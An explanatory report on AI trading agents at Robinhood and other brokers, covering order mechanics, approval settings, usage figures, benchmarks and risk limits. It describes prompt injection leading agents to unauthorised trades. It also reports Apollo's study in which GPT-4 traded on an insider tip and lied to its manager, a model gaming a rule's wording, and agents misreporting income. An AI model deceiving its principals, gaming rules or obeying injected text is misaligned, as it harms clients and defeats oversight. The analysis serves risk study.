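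Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. Robinhood (2026) announced only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States. By 27 October, the in-app agents were working but still at an early stage, according to chief executive Vlad Tenev's remarks to investors (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026).

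### One order, step by step

Suppose the client with $100,000 moves $10,000 in cash into an account for an agent. Before going to work, the client types in one of Robinhood's sample instructions, which is to buy $100 of a share whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day.

The agent's software sends the client's instruction to a language model, along with a list of available tools. The model has to turn the instruction into conditions it can check. If the instruction is to trade every time a price falls 2%, the fall could be measured from the previous day's close, that day's opening price or the day's highest price, and "every time" could mean once a day or many times. The model may ask the client what they meant, or it may pick one meaning and proceed.

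The model then gets the share's price and the amount of cash in the account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside apps and services. Robinhood runs an MCP server with a set of tools, each of which does one job, such as returning a price or placing an order. Because the standard is open, the same server works with Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The model names a tool and fills in the details, such as the share's ticker symbol. The agent's software sends the request to the server and adds the reply to the text the model reads before its next step. MCP carries these requests and replies but does not check whether a trade is sensible.

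In this example, Robinhood's quote tool returns a current price of $48.80 and a previous close of $50, so the share is down 2.4%. A second tool shows $10,000 available to spend, and a third that customers can buy fractions of this share. At $48.80, $100 buys about 2.05 shares.

Next, the agent can request a preview of the order. It uses separate tools to preview and place orders, so the preview probably helps only if the agent requests one and heeds any warnings. If the client has to approve trades, the order waits until the client responds. Otherwise, the agent places the order, which then goes through the broker's pre-trade checks and on to the market.

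The client gets a push notification when the agent trades, and a live feed in the app shows the agent's activity and its profit or loss. The notification comes too late for the client to refuse that trade, but it may prompt them to stop the next one.

Some developers add their own checks between the model and the broker. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* documents an open-source example. The program collects the customer's holdings and available cash, along with prices for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and anything else the customer owns. It gives the model this data and asks for orders. A risk gate then rejects some of the orders, and Robinhood reviews the rest.

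The program submits the remaining orders only if the individual agent's tick box is checked and a server setting, which nobody can change from the ordinary screen, is on. The server setting is off by default. While it is off, the program completes the whole process but records each order as skipped, so the user can see what the agent would have done before risking any money. The model only proposes orders, and ordinary code decides whether to send them. An agent that can use the order tool directly has no such check unless someone builds one.

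### What the agent can see and spend

Robinhood's main protection is that the agent can trade only with the money in a separate account, not with the client's other $90,000. This also makes the agent less useful, because it cannot rebalance the whole $100,000 unless the client moves more holdings into its account, and each transfer weakens the protection. Finder adds that the agent's account cannot be a retirement account, so the agent also can't avoid tax by trading in a retirement account first.

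An outside agent can read the account numbers, holdings, balances, order history and watchlists of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including those it can't trade in. This can help the agent avoid duplicating investments. For example, it has less reason to buy bonds if the customer already holds $40,000 in a bond fund in another account. However, the data also goes to the company that runs the model, under that company's terms. If a client with $100,000 at Robinhood lets an agent trade $10,000 of it, that company receives data on the full $100,000.

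At Robinhood's May launch, the spending limit and the option to approve every purchase applied to its credit card for agents. In the announcement, the limit on an agent's trading was the amount the customer deposited. Roberts reports that customers of the in-app service can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

The client can lose no more than the $10,000 deposit as long as the agent cannot borrow. Robinhood's agreement for employees testing the in-app agent allowed for margin accounts, which let customers trade with borrowed money. According to Finder, agents can now buy options and cryptocurrency as well as shares, but they cannot transfer or lend cryptocurrency or place orders that combine several options.

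### Who has to say yes

Robinhood has three kinds of AI service that can prepare a trade, and they treat approval differently.

| Service | What happens by default before a trade | Can it trade without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex assistant | It fills in an order ticket, and the customer must confirm it | No |
| In-app agents | The customer must approve each trade | Yes, once the customer turns approvals off |
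| Outside agents | It depends on the agent and its instructions, and not every customer has the broker's approval setting | Yes, if the customer has told it to |

Robinhood's terms for Cortex require the customer to press the final button after seeing the price, quantity, order type and fees, so Cortex stays at Act with approval. An in-app agent also starts at that level, but the customer can move it to Act autonomously by changing one setting. The employee agreement warned testers that if the agent traded while they were away from the app, they might miss quotes and disclosures they would normally see when placing a trade themselves.

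Robinhood said in May that outside agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", and Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* described the previews as optional. A customer can tell an agent to ask before placing an order, but the model may fail to follow that instruction in a long conversation. A setting on the broker's side could hold the order until the customer approves it, whatever the model does. Robinhood is introducing approvals for outside agents, but Finder reports that some customers still don't have them.

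Another planned feature, Loops, would turn an instruction into a standing task. The agent might check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions are met, or look for opportunities overnight. Roberts included Loops among the tasks that agents could carry out at the September launch, but Robinhood announced that day that they were coming soon. Robinhood's product page still listed Loops as coming soon at the end of October, as did Finder in mid-November, so they had probably not been released by then.

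Requiring a customer to approve each trade works poorly when an agent runs in a loop. If the agent finds a trade at 3 a.m., the opportunity may be gone before the customer wakes up to approve it. Customers who want the agent to catch such trades will have a reason to turn approvals off, in addition to the fatigue that already makes people stop reading approval requests.

### What other brokers do by default

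Several other firms give AI agents access to customers' accounts. Roberts says that eToro, Public and Coinbase accept outside agents through MCP, but Finder says that Public keeps the AI inside its own app. The two sources may be describing different products or dates. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) covers Coinbase for Agents, which launched in June 2026, and the German broker Scalable Capital.

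| Firm | What an agent can do | What happens by default before a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, in-app agents | Research and trade in a separate account | The customer approves |
| Coinbase for Agents | Trade, pay and run workflows within limits the user sets | Not reported |
| Public | Work through an outside connection or only in the app, depending on the account | Not reported |
| eToro | Connect to the customer's account through MCP | Not reported |
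| Scalable Capital | Analyse portfolios and initiate trades | Not reported |

Roberts, Finder and The News International do not report whether agents at the last four firms ask for approval before each order by default. Coinbase's limits do not make this clear, because an agent that may spend up to $500 could ask before every purchase or never ask. The word "initiate" is also unclear for Scalable Capital, since it could mean sending an order or only filling in a ticket. The four services could therefore be at either the third or fourth level.

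The default matters because many customers will probably never change it. It matters even more if the service can make payments as well as trades. A customer can at least sell a share that an agent bought by mistake, but can usually recover a completed cryptocurrency payment only if the recipient agrees to return it.

### How many people use agents

Robinhood's figures measure several different things, and some sound larger than they are.

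| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 29 million | All Robinhood customers, whether or not they want an agent |
| Over 150,000 in late September, about 200,000 by mid-November | Customers who had opened an agentic account |
| Over $250 million in late October | Assets held in those accounts |
| More than $1.6 billion | The total value of trades |
| Almost 30 million a day | Times that agents used Robinhood's tools |

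Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood says they used its tools that often, and looking up a price counts as using a tool. Agents also could not have made 30 million trades a day, because at even $10 each, the trades would total $300 million a day and pass $1.6 billion within a week. Thirty million tool uses a day across 150,000 accounts is about 200 per account, which is plausible for agents that check prices repeatedly.

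The 200,000 customers are about 0.7% of the total, and some may have opened an account without ever letting an agent trade. The $250 million averages about $1,250 per customer, and that sum is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion that 金融界 reports on Robinhood's whole platform. Most customers who try agents therefore seem to be risking fairly small sums, although a few may have large accounts.

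The $1.6 billion is more than six times the money in the accounts, which suggests frequent trading, though the ratio may overstate it because the $1.6 billion is a notional figure. For options, notional value can mean the value of the underlying shares, which is much larger than what the customer paid. The figures also don't include how many trades customers approved, so they can't be used to work out how many accounts operate at the fourth level.

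Small balances make running costs important. Robinhood offers one of OpenAI's cheaper models free until the end of 2026 and charges for others by usage. It also sells access to extra data for agents, mostly for $10 a month per source after a free trial. One subscription costs $120 a year, or nearly 10% of a $1,250 account. The agent would have to earn that much extra to cover the data, and the evidence on whether agents make money is mixed.

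### How an order can go wrong

An agent's order can contain many of the same mistakes as a draft or a proposal. Letting a model trade adds several others, some of which can occur even if the investment idea was sound.

A misread instruction can be expensive when the agent acts on it repeatedly. In the example, the client probably meant to buy $100 of the share once on any day it fell 2%. Suppose the agent checks the price every minute and buys whenever the share is at least 2% below the previous day's close. If the price stays that low for 100 minutes, the agent makes 100 purchases and spends the entire $10,000.

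A $200 cap on each trade would not help, because each order is for only $100. An approval step probably would, because even a careless client would wonder why a second request came a minute after the first. With approvals off, the client receives 100 notifications, which help only if the client is looking at the phone.

**Stale data** can lead an agent to place the wrong order. Robinhood's tool provides current prices, but the model may reuse a figure from earlier in the conversation or rely on an old news article. The in-app agent that employees tested also remembered the customer's holdings and past conversations, which influenced its later actions. If a customer told it in January that they didn't need cash, then started saving for a house in March, the agent could keep investing the money meant for the deposit. Testers could ask the agent to show and correct its memory, but they had to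 think to ask.

An order can become stale while it waits for approval. Suppose the agent proposes the $100 purchase at 10 a.m., when the share is at $48.80, and the client approves it at 3 p.m. By then the price has recovered to $50.50, above yesterday's close, so the condition for buying no longer holds. The client may still be looking at the morning's explanation. A well-designed system would check the price again after approval or let the request expire.

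**Repeated orders** can result from a lost message. For example, an agent sends an order for $2,000 of a fund, and the connection fails before the broker's reply arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the order went through. If it tries again and the first order did succeed, the client ends up with $4,000 of the fund. The agent can avoid this by checking the order history before it retries, which Robinhood's tools allow. A broker can prevent duplicates more reliably by having the agent put a unique number on each order and rejecting any number it has already accepted.

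An order can also be **partly completed**. Suppose the agent places a limit order for 100 shares at $40, and only 60 are available at that price. The order for the other 40 stays open. If the agent orders another 100 because the task is unfinished, the client could end up with 200 shares and $8,000 invested instead of $4,000. Ordering only the missing 40 could also buy too many, because the original order might still be filled. The agent has to either leave that order alone or cancel it and confirm the cancellation before sending a new one.

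Older trading software had these faults too, and programmers know how to write fixed rules against them. A language model may not follow such rules consistently, so ordinary code should handle retries and cancellations even when the model chooses what to buy.

### Text that the agent mistakes for an instruction

When an agent reads the news, its model receives the customer's request, the broker's replies and web pages written by strangers as one run of text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A prompt injection is outside text that the model follows as if it were the customer's instruction. It could appear on a web page, in a social media post or in the output of another tool.

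*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of agents that trade and pay without approval of each transaction. Its main point is that a fault in one part of the system can cause harm in another. For example, a prompt injection changes what the model writes, which can lead to an unauthorised trade in the customer's account. The broker's systems may be working correctly, because the customer did authorise the agent that placed the order. The paper also notes that the safety of trading through MCP depends on the security of the protocol, and that a malicious tool connected by the customer can do as much harm as a malicious web page.

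The tasks that brokers advertise normally involve reading text written by strangers. Robinhood suggests asking an agent to weigh news and social sentiment about a company, and one of its paid data sources tracks online chatter about thousands of shares. Someone who owned a thinly traded share could profit if a misleading post led many agents to buy it. A convincing false story might be enough, even if the post contained no instructions to the agents.

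The separate account and the ban on transferring cryptocurrency make it harder to steal money directly. They do not prevent bad purchases by the agent or protect the information it can read from the customer's other accounts. If the agent can also send messages or visit websites, outside text might lead it to disclose that information.

An approval screen is a weak defence here. It would show the client an order for $500 of shares in a small company, perhaps with a sensible explanation from the model, but it might not show the post that prompted the order. The client would have to ask why the agent picked this company, then check the sources.

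### Orders that remain after the agent stops

Robinhood's May announcement describes a button that lets customers disconnect the agent and pause its trading. Under the employee agreement, pausing or deleting an automated task stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. The terms for customers may differ.

Suppose an agent has placed a $2,000 order to buy a stock if its price drops to $45. At noon, the client notices some odd trades and disconnects the agent. At 2 p.m., the price reaches $45 and the order goes through. The client might reasonably think the agent kept trading after being disconnected, but it had placed the order before noon and sent nothing since.

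Disconnecting the agent also removes its access to the tool that cancels orders, so someone else must find and cancel any that are still open. It is safer for the client to disconnect the agent and then go straight to the list of open orders in the app. The client also has to decide what to do with the shares the agent has already bought, which remain in the account.

### Reported losses

The main public evidence about these failures is warnings rather than losses. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond what users intended. According to The News International, FINRA also said that agents' multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit and that general-purpose agents may lack the financial knowledge for complex tasks.

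Roberts, Finder and The News International describe no case in which a customer lost a stated amount because an agent misread an instruction or followed text from an outside source. Mao and colleagues collected evidence of incidents, but their category for direct evidence mixes confirmed incidents with laboratory experiments and demonstrations that an attack is possible, so it cannot show how often customers lose money.

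Such losses may happen without being reported, because the services are new, the accounts are mostly small, and a customer may not recognise an error. Suppose the agent buys $8,000 of a share instead of $4,000. If the price rises 5%, the customer earns an extra $200 and has little reason to complain. If it falls 5%, the customer loses an extra $200 and may blame the market.

Robinhood says that when resolving disputes, its support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. The number of disputes in which the two differed, and the money involved, would be much better evidence of risk than the number of accounts opened. The cause of Citigroup's $48 million loss is public because two regulators investigated it, but regulators are unlikely to investigate a $200 mistake in a customer's account.

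## How well AI agents trade and whether they keep to the rules

An agent that trades without approval has to choose trades worth making and follow its instructions even when breaking them would be profitable. Its account balance after a few weeks is weak evidence that it can do either. The tests that researchers and companies had run by late 2026 give more reason to trust rules enforced by ordinary code than the models' own choices.

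### What a fair test needs

Testing an agent on an old market can be unfair, because the model may have learned from its training data what happened next. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and the real one was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance.

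A test can also let a trading rule use news before it is published. Wang tried a rule that bought a share after good company results and bet against it after bad ones. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade. When he used the minute of publication and traded at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.067% a trade. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version was trading on news that had not yet been published.

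The test must also subtract trading costs. An agent that replaces its whole portfolio once a week and pays 0.1% on each sale and each purchase would spend 52 × 0.2%, or 10.4% of the account, over a year.

The agent's return then needs a comparison, and the simplest is an index fund. But an agent that keeps half its money in cash takes less risk than the fund, so a fair comparison adjusts for that:

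alpha = agent's return − [safe return + beta × (market return − safe return)]

Beta measures how far the account tends to move when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what anyone could have earned by taking the same market risk. In 2022, a fund tracking America's S&P 500 index lost 18.6%. If cash paid 1%, an agent with a beta of 0.5 that lost 8.8% would have beaten the index by almost 10 percentage points, but its alpha would be zero because 8.8% is the loss expected from its beta. Wang's version also subtracts returns that come from favouring small companies, fast-growing companies or recent winners.

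Finally, the test has to last long enough to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose ten agents trade at random, with an average return of zero and a yearly volatility of 16%. Over six weeks, a typical gain or loss is 16% × √(6/52), or 5.4%. The best of the ten will still be up by about 8% on average, and would win a contest among them.

Even a year of trading is a short test. The typical error in Wang's yearly alphas was 7.2 percentage points, so one run would need an alpha of about 14% to rule out luck. Repeating the test helps because results vary between runs of the same model. Two runs that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

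### Contests with live prices

A contest with live prices avoids the memory problem, because a model's training data can't cover days that haven't happened yet. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design of the best-known such contest, Alpha Arena. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures, which let a trader bet on rising or falling prices with borrowed money. The models received prices and other market figures but no news, and made a decision every two or three minutes.

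The contest ended on 3 November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances: $12,231 for Qwen3-Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. GPT-5's balance implies a loss of 59%, but Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports 63%.

Claude's account shows how little an early profit means. Nof1 published a log from 20 October, when Claude had been trading for about 56 hours and was up 23%. Its positions were worth about $91,000, more than seven times the money in the account, so a 1% fall in prices would have reduced the account by over 7%. Two weeks later, Claude had lost 42% of the original $10,000. Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that the contest was too short to establish which model trades best.

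Other tests from 2025, which used models that are now old, gave mixed results on whether agents could make money. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that high scores on general tests did not carry over to managing a portfolio. StockBench tested models only on trading in months after their training had ended, and most failed to beat holding the shares. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents often beat that strategy, but its results varied widely. One agent design trading Tesla shares lost 38.7% with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

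The 2026 contests used newer models. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies, precious metals and a US share index for six weeks from April. Returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Alibaba's Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, although the announcement also credits Kimi K2.5 with the strongest return. Qwen's 9.9% is close to the 8% that the luckiest of ten random traders would earn in the earlier example, but these models could use leverage, which makes results more variable.

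DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades in the HKU test, while Grok made about 200. Frequent trading did not lead to better results. In Nof1's early trial runs, agents took quick, tiny gains that fees erased, until Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades.

### Thousands of customers' agents

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe thousands of accounts, compared with the handful in contests, on two services that their own company built. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, customers put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and a Qwen model traded 12 highly speculative tokens for 21 days. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value.

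Each trade cost 2.3% of the amount traded, so trading an account's whole balance 30 times would halve it even if prices never moved. The agents made about 87 transactions per active account, though most of these probably involved only part of the balance. Together, customers withdrew 92% as much cryptocurrency as they had deposited, which suggests that larger accounts did better than the median or kept more of their money out of the market.

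On the second service, DXAP, most accounts held $10,000 in simulated money and traded futures at live prices. In a week in August 2026, 15% of active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of human traders on the same exchange. The comparison may be unfair to the agents, because the human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, and people who had lost everything may have dropped off it. But by late July the agents had combined losses of $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

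| Test | Models | Period and money | Result | Comparison | How often they traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | Six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Just over two weeks in 2025, $10,000 each | From +22% to −59% | The other models | A decision every two or three minutes |
| HKU's currency test | Ten, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Six weeks in 2026, $100,000 each | From +9.9% to −15.1% | The other models | About 200 to over 1,000 trades each |
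| DX Terminal Pro | Qwen3-235B | 21 days in 2026, customers' money | Median account lost about half | None | About 87 transactions per account |
| DXAP | Mostly Qwen3.7 Plus | June to August 2026, mostly simulated $10,000 accounts | 15% of agents ahead over a week | 53% of human traders ahead | 14,596 executed orders in total |
| Wang's replay of 2026 | Six, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January to November, simulated $100,000 | From −0.6% to +8.1% on average | Index fund: +12.1% | One decision point every five trading days |

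*ForecastGym* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the newest models in any of these tests. The models answered forecasting questions without seeing the market price, and a fixed rule used their forecasts to trade contracts whose prices depend on how likely an event seems. For the four models, these trades lost between 10.9 and 13.8 cents per dollar staked when the rule sold each contract at the next opportunity. The trades lost 3.7 to 5.7 cents when the rule held each contract until the question was settled, but those figures are so uncertain that the true result could be a gain or loss of 20 cents.

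### Picking shares over longer periods

Wang's test gives the best evidence about ordinary shares, because it covers three market periods and repeats many of the runs. Six models chose among 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026, often with names and dates hidden. They couldn't borrow or bet against a share. In 91 runs, no model had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a plausible range from −4.7% to 0.1%.

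Wang also replaced the share in each of the agents' decisions with a random one from the same industry on the same day. An agent with no skill would on average do better than 50% of these random versions, and the real agents did better than 54% of them. The agents tended to choose shares with good news, but they earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with another company's.

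Their timing was poor as well. When share prices peaked in February 2020, the agents had an average of 69% of their money in shares. At the bottom of the crash in March they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had only 42%. A simple rule that followed price trends earned 67.4% that year, more than any agent. The robo-adviser clients who ignored alerts to buy during the same crash, by contrast, kept the shares they already had.

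One apparent exception is a Tsinghua University test described in *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026). It covered Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, with their identities hidden. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% while the main index gained 36.9%. But Kimi lost 24.2%, and Wang reports that most of what the agents earned came from exposure to the market and to particular styles of share. Qwen's gain came from one run in a rising market, so it is weak evidence that the model could do as well again.

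Wang's models were small or mid-sized, so a stronger one might do better. Barton and colleagues found no sign of that over short periods. They gave three models the same 416 trading situations from DXAP, and Claude Fable 5 chose no better than a Qwen model that cost about one twenty-fifth as much to run. But that test covered seven days of cryptocurrency trading, so it provides little evidence about whether a leading model could spot an undervalued company over several years. Even a model that is very good at reading company accounts may find nothing that the price doesn't already reflect, because markets adjust as other traders use the same information.

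### How much comes from the rules around the model

The instructions and software around a model can change its results more than replacing the model does. In Wang's test, adding one sentence that asked for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share holdings by 30.3 percentage points and the largest fall in its portfolio's value by 9.4 points. The added sentence reduced risk but did not help the model choose better shares.

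On DXAP, customers set their appetite for risk on a scale of one to five, and that setting largely determined how much the agent borrowed. The typical position was five times the money behind it in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, though forced closures were six times as common in the most volatile. The exchange forces a position to close, or liquidates it, when losses have used up most of the money behind it. The layout of the data also affected which tokens the agents chose. Their screen displayed the three fastest-rising tokens, and they chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which they couldn't see.

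Barton and colleagues asked the model to calculate how far the price could move before a liquidation. Agents that did this calculation borrowed just as much as those that didn't, and had more liquidations. Automatically closing each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain worked better, improving the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. Even the best exit rule, however, did not make the agents profitable.

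The most detailed record of agents following rules comes from Hygentra, a company that sells them. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined 2,627 trades by four of Hygentra's agents between February and August 2026. Most were simulated, but the 483 since 21 July were real. For each trade, a language model chose the asset, the direction and a stop-loss, the price at which the position would close to limit the loss. Ordinary software then opened and closed the position.

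About 97.5% of the money-losing price movement fell within the stops. For example, if a trade had a 1% stop and lost 1.2%, 1 percentage point counted as within the stop and 0.2 as outside it. This is a good result, but it measures how well the engine worked, since the model had no way to hold on to a losing position.

The paper also reports that no agent took more risk after a loss. It tested this by checking whether agents widened their stops. This check would miss an agent that kept a 1% stop but doubled the size of its next trade. About 89% of the records don't include trade size, so nobody can use them to rule that out.

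Keeping to the rules did not make an agent profitable. The busiest of the four made 1,507 trades and lost an average of 0.043% on each. If every stop had worked perfectly, the average loss would still have been 0.023%. The most profitable agent was also the one that broke a rule. It exceeded its limit of five open positions for 28 days, at one point holding seven, so evidently nothing blocked the extra trades.

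### Thirteen days without stop-losses

From 13 to 25 August, Hygentra's engine could not carry out stop-losses or take profits, although its agents were already placing real orders. According to Naja and colleagues, the company had switched these functions off on purpose while moving its systems, and the agents went on holding positions that they had opened with stops.

Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on each of two days during the outage. Other processes, such as jobs that compare the company's records with the exchange's, closed 30 positions that the agents would normally have closed under their own rules. This happened to help the results.

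| Agent | Sum of returns on all trades | Without the 30 affected trades |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout agent | +9.9 points | −4.7 points |
| Trend-following agent | +37.0 points | +29.6 points |

These figures add up the percentage return on each trade, so they don't measure how much an account would have grown. But they show that the breakout agent made all its profit during a period when its safeguards were off. Someone who saw only its total would have concluded that the agent and its rules worked well together.

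The outage may also have made the stop-loss figures look better than they should. When the engine restarted, it recorded old stops at their original prices. If the market had moved well past one of those prices by then, the recorded loss would be smaller than what the account could have lost.

DXAP had a similar failure. In one 48-hour period, a software limit left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective exits. In both cases, the model had specified an exit and the surrounding software didn't provide it. Client approval before the trade would not have helped, because the client would have seen a sensible order with a stop-loss attached.

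### The insider-trading simulation

Tests of profit and stop-losses don't show whether an agent will break the law when doing so is profitable. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested this in 2023 with GPT-4, now a very old model. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn describe the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4 act as a share trader for a fictional company and gave it a private space to reason before acting.

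The simulated manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague predicted a market downturn, and GPT-4 searched for other good trades but found none. Then another employee passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had already read that management disapproved of insider trading, or trading on important information that the public doesn't have.

GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it hid the real reason for the trade in its report to the manager, usually by citing market trends instead. When the manager asked directly, it generally denied having known about the merger. Nobody had told it to trade on the tip or to lie. Removing any one source of pressure made the misconduct less common, and removing all of them reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

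Later tests have looked at other kinds of misconduct. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues asked models to play the head of a financial firm who could use customers' money to repay the firm's debts. The models varied widely in their willingness to do so, and both the prospect of profit and the strength of regulation affected their answers. However, the models were answering questions about a fictional scenario and had no account to trade with.

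Nof1 saw a milder kind of evasion while developing Alpha Arena, when it temporarily barred a test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning included complaints about the limit. It then followed the wording of the rule but not its purpose by issuing a meaningless change of plan, with a neutral explanation, before going back to holding.

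In *LiveMACE* (2026), five models traded shares and cryptocurrency with simulated money for about a month in April and May. Their scores for keeping to the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.75 for Grok 4.20, 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max, which scored lowest, had won Alpha Arena six months earlier, so a model that earns a good return does not necessarily follow its instructions.

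Customers' agents have broken instructions without any sign of intent. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Others reported income from payments that the simulated exchange never made. On DX Terminal Pro, the share of trades involving something the agent had made up fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks. These look like failures of memory and accuracy, whereas GPT-4 had received the tip and left it out of its explanation. Both can mislead a client who relies on the agent's explanation.

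### Whether the scenario was too artificial

The three-quarters figure from Apollo's experiment doesn't show how often a trading agent would break the law in ordinary use, when it would receive no illegal tip on most days. The experiment's designers tempted the model by supplying the pressure, the tip and a manager to deceive, and by removing the honest alternatives. A model might also treat such a neat story as fiction or recognise it as a test.

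But the experiment was designed to test whether a model trained to be honest could behave this way without being told to, and GPT-4 did. Some of the experiment's conditions are also common in practice. Nof1 told its models to maximise profit, and a customer might easily do the same. An agent that can read its owner's work email might accidentally come across news of a merger while looking for a meeting time.

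It is less clear how much has changed since 2023. Developers have had three years to train models against this behaviour, and the scenario is so well known that newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. A current model that passes the test may be more honest, or it may just recognise the scenario. A more convincing test would hide new tips among thousands of routine messages and compare the agent's explanations with a record of what it had read.

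### Which trades could do without approval

The evidence doesn't support letting a model choose shares, borrow or decide when to leave the market without the client's approval. The better-designed tests found no reliable advantage over an index fund, and some agents lost money quickly. Requiring approval wouldn't improve the agent's choices, but it does slow the agent down and give the client a chance to notice an unfamiliar company or remember that the money is for a house deposit.

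A customer with a small account and no borrowing might reasonably give up that chance for convenience or fun. If the agent in a $1,250 account picks shares about as well as random selection would, most of the expected cost comes from trading fees, data subscriptions and a less diversified portfolio. The low stakes are a reason to allow the experiment, whether or not the agent trades well.

The case for letting AI agents trade without approval is strongest when the trades follow a rule the client has already approved, such as rebalancing to a 60/40 target, because these trades don't require predicting prices. Betterment's coding errors and the August outage show that someone must still keep checking that the code is running.

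Misconduct is a harder problem, because approval offers little protection against an agent that hides its reasons. Apollo's simulated manager received a plausible report, and a client would probably approve a plausible order. A firm could instead control what information the agent can read and keep its own record of that information, so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's account. An agent with access to confidential information about a company shouldn't trade in that company's securities, even with approval, until tests show that current models refuse to act on illegal tips and report them honestly.

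## Limits and kill switches when no one approves each trade

When no one approves each trade, people have to control the agent by setting limits before it starts, watching it, and stopping it if necessary. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) treats the design of the system, including its limits, as the decision that now matters most, ahead of any single trade. A firm reviewing one of the agent's trades must now ask who set the limits that allowed it.

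Ordinary code, not the model, should enforce these limits, as it does in the open-source program for Robinhood. Gong's four-layer design for a financial agent puts execution and its controls in a separate layer, after the layers that read data, reason and choose a strategy.

### How much an agent can lose before it stops

A simple estimate shows what the limits need to achieve if an agent starts placing bad orders:

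loss before the stop ≈ orders per minute × order size × loss per dollar traded × minutes until someone acts

If the agent places ten $500 orders a minute for 45 minutes, it trades $225,000. At a loss of 1% per dollar traded, it loses $2,250. It can do this with less than $225,000 if the broker lets it reuse the money from sales at once, because it can then buy and sell the same shares repeatedly, losing a little each time to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

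The loss per dollar is hard to know in advance, and any shares the agent still holds can keep losing value after it stops trading, so the real loss may be larger than the estimate. The estimate is still useful for choosing controls, because each control reduces at least one of the four terms.

### The checks before an order leaves

The first pre-trade check compares the order with a list of permitted assets. It stops an agent that picks the wrong ticker symbol, buys options in an account meant for funds, or acts on a misleading post about a tiny company. The agent can still buy far too much of a permitted asset.

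The second check limits the size of an order, preferably in both money and number of shares, because a money limit fails if the price is missing, as it was on Citigroup's screen. This check catches an extra zero but can miss a large order that arrives in pieces. If the broker refuses a $5,000 purchase, a language model may try ten purchases of $500 simply to finish the task, without intending to evade the limit. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, expects firms to check the running total as well as each piece, and to prevent traders from splitting a blocked order to get it through.

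The next limit is a price range, or collar, which rejects orders priced too far from the market. A 2% range around a market price of $48.80 would block a buy order that an agent mistakenly entered at $488. A market order has no price to compare, so the broker has to add a worst acceptable price. Because the range moves with the market, 19 orders that each push a thinly traded share up by 1% can all pass, even though together they raise the price by 21%.

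The check on total exposure adds the new order to the account's holdings and the orders still waiting. Suppose the limit is $10,000 and the agent holds $7,000 of shares, with $2,500 of purchases waiting. The check should reject a new $1,000 order, but it will let the order through if it counts only the holdings. An overall limit can also miss a concentrated portfolio. CFA Institute describes a case in which too much risk builds up in one place without any single trade breaching a limit. Separate limits for each company or industry would help, but an agent that keeps buying and selling the same shares could still stay within them all, because its holdings never grow.

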